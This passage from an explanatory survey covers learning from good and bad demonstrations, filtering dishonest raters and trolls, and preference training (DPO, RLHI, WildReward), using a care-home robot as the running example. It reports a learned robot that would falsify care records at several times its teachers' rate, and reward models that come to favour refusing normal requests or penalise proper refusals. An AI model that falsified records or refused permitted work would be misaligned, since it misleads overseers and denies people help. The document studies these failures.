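Here d is how often the policy would encounter each situation and take each action in it. KL is the same measure of difference as in the Diplomacy planner. The first term rewards resembling the good demonstrators, the second rewards differing from the bad ones, and α sets the weight of the second.

Subtracting a divergence can make training difficult. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest value, but one bowl minus another can have several dips. Writing out the two divergences shows why that doesn't happen here:

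(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d log d_good + α Σ d log d_bad

The second and third sums are linear in d, so they don't affect convexity. The first is a convex function multiplied by 1 − α, so the whole function is convex as long as α is at most 1. When α is exactly 1, the first sum vanishes and the function is linear. Above 1, the function is concave. The two divergences combine this way because both contain the term d log d. Hoang and colleagues note that many other measures of difference don't have this property.

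The objective leads to a weight for each action. The pool here is the good set plus the unlabelled set. If r_good is an action's frequency in the good data divided by its frequency in the pool, and r_bad is the same ratio for the bad data, the weight is

w = (r_good / r_bad^α)^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 0.5, this simplifies to r_good² / r_bad. Suppose a resident pulls away while a nurse is dressing her, and this happens equally often in all three sets of data. The table shows how often the nurse responds in each of three ways.

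| Response | Pool | Good | Bad | Weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug at the sleeve | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 5% |
| Step back and wait | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.33 | 79% |
| Ask a colleague to try | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 16% |

Stepping back gets sixteen times the weight of tugging. Without the bad data (α = 0), it would get only twice the weight. An action that is equally common in all three sets, such as saying good morning, gets a weight of 1. The last column shows each weight multiplied by the pool frequency, rescaled so that the results add up to 100%. These percentages would be the best policy if later events didn't matter.

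The choice of α has a large effect. In the example, an α of 0.2 would give stepping back about 3.4 times the weight of tugging, while an α of 0.8 would give it 8,192 times the weight. Hoang and colleagues used values from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the task, and report good performance over a broad range, but it is easy to try several values in a simulator. Jang and colleagues object to this kind of tuning because trying out settings in the real world is costly and risky, as it would be with nursing home residents.

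ContraDICE has to estimate the frequencies, so it trains one discriminator to distinguish good data from the pool and another to distinguish bad data from the pool. If the first discriminator gives an action a score of c, then r_good is c/(1 − c). A score of 0.57 for stepping back corresponds to the ratio of 1.33 in the example.

The method then uses the weights to guide the training of a function Q, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Finally, it clones the actions in the pool, weighting each in proportion to exp(Q/β), where β is another setting that developers choose. Q matters because a harmless-looking action may lead to trouble later. For example, if rushing breakfast tends to make a resident resist being dressed, and staff in the bad recordings often face that resistance, rushing breakfast can get a low weight too.

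### Results on simulated robots

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on nine simulated tasks. Four involve bodies that run, walk or hop, four involve a robot hand that handles objects such as a pen or a hammer, and one involves a robot arm in a kitchen. Each task had two versions of the data, which gave 18 tests. The good set was a single expert run, and the bad set had 10 or 25 runs. The unlabelled set combined a large amount of low-quality data with some additional expert runs.

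The table gives average scores, where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches a reference expert. ReCOIL was the best of the earlier methods in the comparison.

| Method | Labelled data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE without bad data | Good | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL | Good | 56.6 |
| Cloning the unlabelled set | None | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| Discriminator weighting, adapted | Good and bad | 9.2 |
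| Cloning the one expert run | Good | 2.9 |

The expert demonstrators averaged about 104. The bad data helped most where the good data had not been enough. Adding it raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1 in one version of a task where the hand has to move an object, but one version of the door-opening task was already at expert level without it. ContraDICE reached its best performance with ten bad runs and one good run, whereas without bad runs it needed three to five good ones. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad runs help about as much as one good run.

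The low score for discriminator weighting shows that bad data can also do harm. Hoang and colleagues adapted this method themselves, though, so someone else might find a better adaptation. Deleting data can still be better when good data is plentiful. Given more expert runs, ILID, which discards recordings unconnected to good behaviour, could beat the version of ContraDICE without bad data on the running and walking tasks.

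In most of these tests, "bad" meant unskilled. For the running and walking tasks, the bad runs came from programs that acted at random or were only moderately good. A nurse who yells may be very good at getting people dressed, so the difference between good and bad is much less obvious. Jang and colleagues' tests of SafeDICE were closer to the nurse's case, because on three of their tasks both kinds of demonstrator were skilled and only the bad ones broke safety limits. But those tests also used simulated robots. None of these experiments tested manners, so we can only infer that the methods would work for social behaviour.

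### A slow careful teacher and a fast careless one

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) deals with skill and safety separately and doesn't need examples labelled as bad. It learns from two sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other skilled but possibly unsafe. The policy imitates the skilled demonstrators as closely as it can while using only actions that the safe demonstrators also took, however rarely, in the same kind of situation. A care robot could learn this way from a gentle nurse who takes half an hour to help a patient eat breakfast and a brusque one who takes ten minutes. It would copy only those of the brusque nurse's shortcuts that the gentle nurse sometimes took too.

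DexDICE stayed within the safety limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks and had the best task score of any safe method on 19. A related method that also tries to match how often the safe demonstrators took each action was about as safe, staying within the limit on 32 tasks, but had the best score on only nine.

The researchers also tested DexDICE on a real wheeled robot, which had to reach a goal without getting too close to two obstacles. A person drove the robot with a joystick to provide ten fast runs, ten cautious ones and 94 others. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without a violation, in about 17 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the cautious runs reached it eight times and took about 36 seconds.

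Ten trials in one arena are not many, but these demonstrations did come from a person. Seo and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an ideal policy, which the trained policy only approximates. The guarantee also assumes that everything the safe demonstrators did was safe. If the gentle nurse sometimes yells, yelling could count as permitted. However, DexDICE discards the least typical 1% of the safe data, and it tolerated moderate noise in the researchers' tests.

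### Who decides what is bad

All of these methods need someone to sort the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, point out that this is slow and subjective, especially with thousands of recordings. Their alternative uses no labels. It assumes that all the teachers are trying to show the same thing and that each recorded action may be a near miss, so it searches nearby actions for a simpler pattern that would explain the data. This makes sense when the errors come from an unsteady hand on a joystick. But a nurse who yells isn't trying to speak calmly and falling slightly short, and if most of the staff skip hand washing, the simplest pattern may be to skip it.

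Labels also depend on what graders are told to look for. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former workers who labelled video for Tesla. The company allegedly told some of them to ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, so that the car would drive more like a person. If so, "good" driving included breaking traffic rules that many people break. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Tesla's labellers mark both good and bad driving, and that according to former staff the system still had trouble stopping for school buses, though the labels may not be the cause.

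The next section covers labellers who are careless or dishonest, but even careful ones leave two technical problems.

The labelled set is usually tiny compared with the pool. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that discriminators tend to become biased when the two sets differ this much in size. With only ten bad shifts, an action may be missing from the bad set by chance. ContraDICE would then give it a very large weight, because r_bad would be close to zero.

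People also tend to label whole recordings, and even a bad shift contains good actions, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge in their UNIQ paper. Comparing good and bad data helps, since actions common to both tend to cancel out. But if most of the bad recordings come from night shifts, ordinary night-time work will look bad too. ContraDICE also compares how often each situation occurs in the good and bad data, so if most of the yelling happened with residents who resist care, a robot might learn to avoid those residents.

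### The same action in another situation

Raising one's voice is rude to a resident who is slow to get up, but considerate to one who is hard of hearing. These methods score an action together with the situation, so in principle they can learn this difference. To do so, they need examples of both cases and data that records who is hard of hearing. Otherwise they will learn a single compromise score for raising one's voice, whoever the resident is.

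Another limitation is that the discriminators in the detailed version of ContraDICE's algorithm take as input only the situation that follows an action, not the action itself. If a resident flinches when someone speaks to her sharply, the flinch can count against the sharp tone. If she shows no reaction and nothing else in the next moment of the recording differs, the discriminators will score the sharp tone the same as a kind one.

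### Bad behaviour that nobody labelled

Labelling yelling as bad doesn't teach a robot that false records are bad. Suppose the developer chose the good shifts for how staff spoke to residents, so 10% of entries in the care records are false in both the good set and the pool. If the bad set has the same rate, false entries get a weight of 1 and the robot copies them at that 10% rate.

The result would be worse if the nurses who yell happened to be careful with paperwork, so that only 2% of the entries in the bad set were false. With α at 0.5, ContraDICE would give a false entry a weight of 5 and a true one a weight of about 0.92. If we ignore later consequences, the robot would then falsify about 38% of its entries, nearly four times the rate of the staff it learned from. The objective rewards any difference from the people who yell, including a difference in honesty. A developer who used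 this method to remove yelling would therefore have to check the robot's record-keeping separately.

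## Deciding which people and labels to trust

Learning from good and bad demonstrations works only if the labels are right, but some labellers are careless and a few may want the system to misbehave. Suppose the care robot's developer asks everyone on a ward, including visitors, to watch short clips of staff with residents and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. When a rating looks odd, the developer has to work out whether it is a mistake, a prank or an opinion.

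A single odd rating is weak evidence that a rater is misleading the system, but people who do this tend to do it repeatedly. Suppose half the raters are pranksters who give the wrong answer 80% of the time, the others are always right, and the developer has a rough classifier that is right about 80% of clips. The classifier will disagree with a prankster 68% of the time and with an honest rater 20% of the time. After one mismatch, the probability that the rater is a prankster is 77%, so a developer who banned people after a single mismatch would be wrong almost one time in four. After seven mismatches in ten ratings, the probability is 99.7%.

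### Helpers and trolls

Ju and colleagues at Meta tested this idea in 2022 with SafetyMix, a benchmark for learning from a mixture of honest and dishonest users. They started with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written, each labeled safe or unsafe. For half of the messages, the writers had tried to make the label hard to guess, for example by being offensive without swearing. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and changed some of the labels. They then trained a classifier on only 200 messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled ones.

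Helpers labelled everything correctly. The trolls came in several types:

- **Ordinary trolls** flipped 80% of their labels.
- **Master trolls** did the same, but with the difficult messages.
- **Lazy trolls** added random labels.
- **Safe trolls** marked everything as safe, and **unsafe trolls** marked everything as unsafe.
- **Gaslight trolls** supplied only difficult unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

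A filter has no access to the true labels, so it has to find suspicious labels by cross-validation. The developer splits the training messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every message a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it.

Removal by example deletes each message whose label differs from the prediction. Removal by user deletes everything from anyone whose labels differ too often. Combined removal deletes everything from the worst users, then the suspicious messages from everyone else. The developer trains a model on the remaining messages, uses it to clean the small validation set in the same way, and then trains the final classifier.

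The table shows the final classifier's error rate when all users are helpers and when half are trolls. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Training | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Safe trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Removal by example | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Removal by user | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
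| Combined removal | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Combined removal did best against ordinary trolls, with an error rate of 12%. Removing whole users did worse than removing single messages, probably because ordinary trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly and a training set of 200 is too small to lose them. The user's record therefore helped only when combined with a check on each message. The combined filter caught 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad messages, but nearly half of what it deleted was good.

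These filters also need mostly correct labels to start from. When half of all labels were wrong, standard training produced a classifier about as inaccurate as guessing, and a classifier that inaccurate can't identify anyone's mistakes.

### Blending the message with the person

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer filter, which scores each message partly on its own merits and partly on its author's record:

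score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here f is the probability that the cross-validation classifier gave to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the same user's other messages. Suppose α is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5, and a message scores 0.6 on its own. If the user's other messages average 0.2, the score falls to 0.4 and the filter would delete the message. If they average 0.9, the score rises to 0.75 and the filter would keep it.

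When α = 1, the score depends only on the message, not on its author. Ju and colleagues write that α = 0 does this, which contradicts their formula. The discrepancy probably comes from an earlier version of the score, which *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes as the message's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores. In that version, α = 0 does remove the author's influence. But a sum would have been a poor choice because the scores are never negative, so a troll could become more trusted just by posting more.

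The blended score cut the error rate to 15% with ordinary trolls and did no harm when everyone was a helper. It hardly helped with unsafe trolls, where the error rate was 21%, compared with 22% without a filter.

### Subtle abuse that everyone marks as safe

No filter beat standard training against gaslight trolls. One method, which mixes the user's label with the classifier's own prediction during training, matched standard training's 21% error rate, and all the others did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contains no difficult unsafe messages with the right label. The classifier learns from the trolls that subtle abuse is safe, so its predictions match their labels. Removal by example caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of what it deleted was good.

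Removal by user caught 63% of these messages and deleted nothing else, yet it had the highest error rate of all, 38%. The researchers do not explain why.

A care home could have this problem without any trolls. If staff often say things like "are we being a good girl today?" in a warm voice, and everyone who rates the clips finds this acceptable, comparing the raters won't reveal anything wrong. The developer would need labels from people who notice the condescension, such as the residents.

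### A chatbot on a public website

In August 2022 Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a website open to adults in the United States. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, with a reason such as "off topic" or "rude". Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' own messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

Ju and colleagues tested their filters on 527 of these messages from 81 conversations. Scores that took the user's other messages into account identified poor messages more accurately than scores based on each message alone. This evidence from real people supports the SafetyMix result, but the researchers tested only detection and didn't train a chatbot on the filtered messages.

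Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) did go on to train one in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They analysed about 228,000 conversations and classed 26% as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages in the conversation. Crowdworkers judged 46% of users' messages to be good in the adversarial conversations, compared with 75% in the others.

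The feedback from adversarial users was much better than their messages. When they called a reply off topic or nonsensical, crowdworkers agreed with them slightly more often than with other users. Their thumbs up was less reliable. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that adversarial users liked, compared with 92% for other users. (The next section covers users who praise harmful answers.) So a person's manners are a poor guide to whether their labels are honest. A nurse who yells at residents may still report accurately which of her colleagues yell, so a filter should keep or drop her ratings based on how accurate her past ratings were.

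Xu and colleagues then used the feedback to train a reward model that predicts whether people would call a reply good.

| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad replies | Accuracy on safe and unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Users' feedback | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' feedback, filtered by user | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered feedback | 89.2% | 87.6% |

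Filtering by user raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. Labels from crowdworkers raised it by 8 points, although there were about 23,000 labels compared with 94,000 user reactions. The comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because they also supplied the test labels. Adding the filtered user feedback to the crowdworkers' labels improved general accuracy slightly but made the model worse at recognising unsafe replies. Paying for fewer, more careful labels seems to have helped more than filtering many casual ones.

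Copying users made the chatbot's replies worse. When the researchers added everything users had typed to the training data of a small version of the chatbot, the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. They got better results by using the reward model to label the chatbot's own past replies, then training the chatbot to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. People judged 94.4% of the final model's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

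### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Demonstrators vary as much as raters do. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, a method that estimates each person's skill while it learns the policy. It needs no labels or test scores, but the developer has to know who made each recording.

ILEED assumes that in situation s, demonstrator i chooses action a with probability

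πᵢ(a | s) = ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / N

Here π* is the best policy, N is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the person's expertise, between 0 and 1. She follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. Her expertise can depend on the situation. ILEED learns which skills each situation requires and which each person has, and ρ is high when the person's skills match those required.

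Training adjusts the policy and the expertise estimates together to make the recordings as probable as possible. Suppose there are four possible actions and the current policy gives one of them a probability of 0.5. If someone with an expertise of 0.8 takes that action, it influences the policy 89% as strongly as it would in ordinary cloning. If her expertise is 0.2, it has only 33% as much influence, because she could easily have chosen the action at random.

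Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. For one task, six people of varying ability provided 300 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm placing a square nut on a rod. With only the two worst operators' demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 39% for a strong version of cloning. With all 300, both reached 78%, so ILEED had no advantage when there was enough good data. ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players in the order of their actual ratings, although its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

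The test most relevant to a care home used three simulated demonstrators. Each was an expert at one task and almost always acted randomly on the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70, while the best single demonstrator scored 0.44. A robot could perhaps learn lifting from the nurse who lifts residents most safely and conversation from someone else. When all three demonstrators were experts at everything, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

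Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of bad behaviour is simple. It treats incompetence as randomness, but yelling at a resident who resists being dressed and skipping hand hygiene are habits. On the Dutch wards, where skipping hand hygiene was usual, the model would probably fit the recordings best by treating skipping as correct and the one nurse who always washes as erratic.

### Correcting labels with a few clean ones

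The obvious remedy is to obtain some labels that the developer has good reason to trust. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of these to correct a much larger set of noisy ones. The method builds on the observation that people mislabel some items more often than others. For example, nearly everyone notices when an assistant books a meeting for the wrong time, but people disagree more about whether a reply is kind.

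CleanRM therefore estimates two error rates for each item: μ, the probability that a good item gets a bad rating, and ν, the probability that a bad item gets a good one. It uses these rates to estimate the true rating from each noisy one. It then compares the estimates with the clean labels by optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Two items are further apart if their labels differ or their texts have different meanings. Training adjusts the error rates to reduce the total distance.

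The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ is the usual loss for an item with a good rating and ℓ₀ is the loss for a bad one, the corrected versions are

good rating: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

bad rating: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose raters on a ward are lenient about a kind of remark. They rate 10% of the good remarks as bad (μ = 0.1) and 30% of the bad ones as good (ν = 0.3). A good rating then contributes 1.17ℓ₁ − 0.17ℓ₀ to the loss, and a bad rating contributes 1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁. The bad rating has more influence because lenient raters rarely give one by mistake. If a remark really is good, the average loss is 0.9 times the good-rating expression plus 0.1 times the bad-rating one, which equals ℓ₁. The errors therefore cancel on average if the estimated rates are right.

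Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets of rated chatbot replies. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, more often for some items than for others. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best earlier method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
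| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

When CleanRM estimated a single error rate for the whole dataset instead of separate rates for each item, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. Its lead also depends on the measure, because two older methods had a lower mean absolute error on all three datasets.

The researchers then used the reward models to train chatbots. One model, Qwen3-8B, was tested on HarmBench, which uses prompts designed to get harmful answers. With the uncorrected reward model, 66.5% of its answers were safe, compared with 74.9% with the best earlier method and 79.4% with CleanRM.

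These tests used only artificial noise. CleanRM's corrections also don't depend on who gave a rating, so it can't take a troll's record into account. Its results depend heavily on which labels are treated as clean. For UltraFeedback, the "true" labels come from GPT-4's scores. On a ward, they might come from the head nurse, and the robot would then correct everyone else's ratings towards her norms.

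### Telling dissent from sabotage

Most of these methods favour raters who agree with other people. Suppose 17 of the 20 raters on a ward accept clips in which staff call residents "sweetie", and three nurses who trained elsewhere reject them. One of the three rates ten clips, four of which include a pet name. The classifier's predictions will differ from her ratings on those four, so a filter that drops raters with more than 30% mismatches would delete all ten of her ratings, including six that nobody disputes. The calculation about pranksters treated each mismatch as independent evidence, but her four mismatches all come from the same disagreement about pet names.

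A visitor who clicks "acceptable" without watching will pass the filter if most clips are acceptable. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a comparison of common spam filters, reports the same problem. On subjective questions, spammers often answer less randomly than honest raters, and most filters caught random clicking far better than repeated identical answers. Some filters were also much more likely than others to remove honest dissenters, even when they identified spammers about equally well. Removing more people usually reduced the variety of opinions without making spam detection more accurate, so the filters worked best when they removed very few.

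A low trust score can also mean that someone has given few ratings. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of 227 raters from how well their ratings fitted with other people's. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had given very few ratings. Using the scores improved the trained chatbots in most tests. But the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under simple voting. Some of these may have been cases where people's norms differed.

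A system can do worse than ignore dissenters. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust value αₖ that can be negative:

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ · (R(A) − R(B)))

R is the reward that the system is learning, and σ turns any number into a probability. If αₖ is negative, the system reverses that person's ratings. This lets it learn even from someone who consistently lies, because their reversed ratings are correct. In a simulated robot task where one of four raters always gave the wrong answer, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, while training that trusted everyone equally almost never succeeded.

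However, reversing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ratings alone can't show whether a ward has 17 honest raters and three saboteurs or three honest raters and 17 saboteurs. In practice, the learned reward follows the larger group's ratings. In simulations, the system found the right reward in all 200 runs with three honest raters and one saboteur, but never with one honest rater and three saboteurs. If the ward's clips were all about pet names, the system would count the three nurses' objections as endorsements. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's ratings could override a valid minority view.

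*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions (noise) from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience (signal). *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, cites research showing that beliefs and identity influence what people find offensive. People can easily treat such differences as errors. Pan and colleagues, for example, illustrate noise with two appropriate replies, one practical and one comforting. They take the practical one as the true preference, so anyone who prefers the comforting one counts as adding noise.

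A developer could look for a pattern shared by a group of raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate correct answer for each group to distinguish its shared view from one person's spam. In simulations, the method recovered the minority's answers even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as spam rose from none to 25%. The method needs enough people from each group to rate the same items, and three nurses may be too few. Trolls can also coordinate, so agreement within a group doesn't prove that its members are sincere.

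Control questions may work better on a small ward. When Ju and colleagues hired crowdworkers to judge the BlenderBot messages, they hid a conversation with a known answer in each assignment and discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong. A developer could include a clip of a carer slapping a resident. This would expose someone who flips every label without excluding the nurses who object to "sweetie", since they would mark the slap as unacceptable. A careful troll could still pass by answering the obvious questions honestly and lying about the rest.

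The developer could also keep a separate trust score for each topic, much as ILEED does for skills, so that a dispute over pet names wouldn't affect a nurse's ratings of lifting. Before deleting a nurse's ratings, somebody could ask her why she gave them. She might say that "sweetie" is how people talk to children, and the residents can say whether they agree. Asking takes time, but it matters most where the majority is wrong, as in a home where staff protect one another and the ratings of the only person who marks neglect as unacceptable look just like a troll's.

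## Learning from partners' approval and preferences

Once a developer has decided whose ratings to trust, she can train the robot on them. Most of these ratings are comparisons, such as the head nurse's choice between two recordings of the robot waking a resident.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each recording a score r and assumes that

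P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference into a probability. (Hosseini and colleagues' formula reduces to this one when every rater has a trust value of 1.) Training adjusts the reward model to lower

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives a score of 2.0 to drawing the curtains and 0.5 to switching on the ceiling light. It then predicts that the nurse will choose the curtains with probability 0.82. If she does, the loss is 0.20. If she chooses the light, the loss is 1.70, and training moves the two scores closer together.

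The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, so no particular score marks the point where behaviour becomes acceptable. If every comparison pairs a rude remark with a ruder one, the model learns which is worse, but not that a decent carer would avoid both.

Developers then use the reward model to train the policy. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the policy after each batch. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, as in the Diplomacy planner. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the original model and r(y) is the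 reward model's score.

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), runs the last formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the rewards, the rewards also follow from the policy:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves only the policy to train:

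loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))])

Here A is the answer people preferred and B is the one they rejected. Training raises the probability of A relative to B, compared with the original model.

Suppose the robot originally says "let's take our pill, sweetie" with probability 0.6 and "here is your pill, Mrs Berg" with probability 0.2, and the residents prefer the second. If training changes these to 0.3 and 0.4, the ratio of the second probability to the first rises fourfold, from 1/3 to 4/3. With β = 1, this implies an 80% chance that a resident prefers the second. With β = 0.1, the ratio would have to rise about a millionfold to imply the same 80%, so a small β lets the comparisons push the policy much further from where it started.

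### People disapprove of things they do

Most staff on the Dutch wards endorsed hand hygiene but seldom practised it. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer a clip with clean hands to one without, the same share as the nurses who said in the questionnaire that they would object to a lapse. The difference in reward is then log 3, or about 1.10. If the developer starts from a clone of the staff and trains it on this reward, the best policy cleans its grippers this often:

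| Penalty weight β | Clean grippers |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 17% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 98% |

The robot can end up far more hygienic than anyone it learned from, but only if people judge clips the way they answered the questionnaire, which nobody has tested. It matters less than usual here if people gave the answers they thought they ought to give, because those answers are fairly good evidence of the injunctive norm.

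Comparisons can also cover prohibitions, which are rarely visible in people's behaviour. For example, a developer can stage a clip of the robot opening a resident's letter and ask people what they think of it.

None of this helps when people approve of the bad behaviour. If 75% of raters liked "sweetie", the same calculation would make the robot say it almost every time.

### Learning from complaints in conversation

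Few people will compare clips for long, so developers look for approval in ordinary use. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented Meta's version, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of its user messages repeat or refine an earlier request in a way that shows what was wrong with the answer, such as "i said 2000 + word", while only 1.25% express praise.

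RLHI has two variants. With user-guided rewrites, the model revises an answer based on the user's next message, and DPO uses the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. With user-based rewards, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst as the preferred and rejected answers.

Both variants use a profile of the user, which a language model writes from the person's past messages. The profile lists up to five points about how the person likes the assistant to respond, for example with statistics. In the DPO loss, every π(y) becomes π(y | x, p), the probability of the answer y given the conversation x and the profile p. The reward model also takes the profile as input.

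Two filters remove poor pairs from the rewrites. The first discards a rewrite if the reward model, using that user's profile, scores it below the original. The second keeps a pair only if the rejected answer is long, its score is above a minimum, and the preferred answer's score is at most one point higher. The reasoning is that short rejected answers and large score gaps usually come from unclear requests. In a test based on real users' conversations, the rewrites improved the model by 2.5 points without filtering and 23.4 points with it.

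For that test, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often o3 judged the new answer better when the model that wrote it could use a profile.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Fits the user | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites that ignore the user's complaint | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
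| Rewards that ignore the profile | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| User-based rewards | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

Complaints or profiles added between four and eight points, but most of the overall gain came without them. The test somewhat favours profiles, because o3 judged the answers against a profile written with the same prompt as in training. Ten people also compared answers and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time.

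The users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers replaced those answers with Llama's before training. The method still worked, which suggests that many complaints would fit almost any first attempt.

### A prejudiced user's profile

Most of the preferences that RLHI puts in a user's profile are harmless. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious tone and 24.1% wanted explanations that beginners could follow. But if a nurse kept asking the assistant to make her handover notes about Roma residents harsher, her profile could well include "prefers critical notes about Roma residents".

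Neither filter checks for this. The first scores the harsher note using her own profile, so her prejudice could raise the note's score. The second uses only length and scores. The only remaining safeguards are an instruction in the rewriting prompt to follow safety and ethical guidelines whatever the user suggests, and whatever the reward model learned about prejudice in its own training. Jin and colleagues report no test of safety or bias, so nobody knows how well these safeguards work.

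When a developer pools everyone's feedback, one prejudiced nurse has little influence. With a personal profile, her views can shape the answers she gets, though the profile should also keep them out of other people's. This may be tolerable when only she reads the answers, but handover notes affect the residents, who have no profile. A developer could at least run the group-swapping test for prejudice with and without her profile, and delete any point in the profile that widens the gap between groups.

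### Complaints about proper refusals

Real complaints also contain an error that has little to do with prejudice. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model directly on WildChat users' reactions, without any comparisons. A language model sorted the reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped most of the neutral reactions and kept about 186,000 examples on the other four levels.

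The reward model estimates the probability that a reaction will exceed each of the three lower levels, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6 out of 4. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a fixed meaning, so a developer can compare it across requests.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test where style and length are misleading, higher than all eight conventional reward models. The next best scored 62.8%. On another standard test, the larger version scored nine points below the best conventional model.

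Some users had complained because the chatbot rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. They then trained the smaller version of the reward model with and without the corrections.

| Test | With corrections | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers refusing when the request is improper | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers answering when the request is normal | 72.0% | 97.0% |

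Without the corrections, the reward model had learned that refusing is nearly always bad. With them, it handled improper requests better but also began to favour refusing normal ones. A few hundred labels evidently determine where the model draws the line between the two, and moving that line in either direction makes some of its judgements worse.

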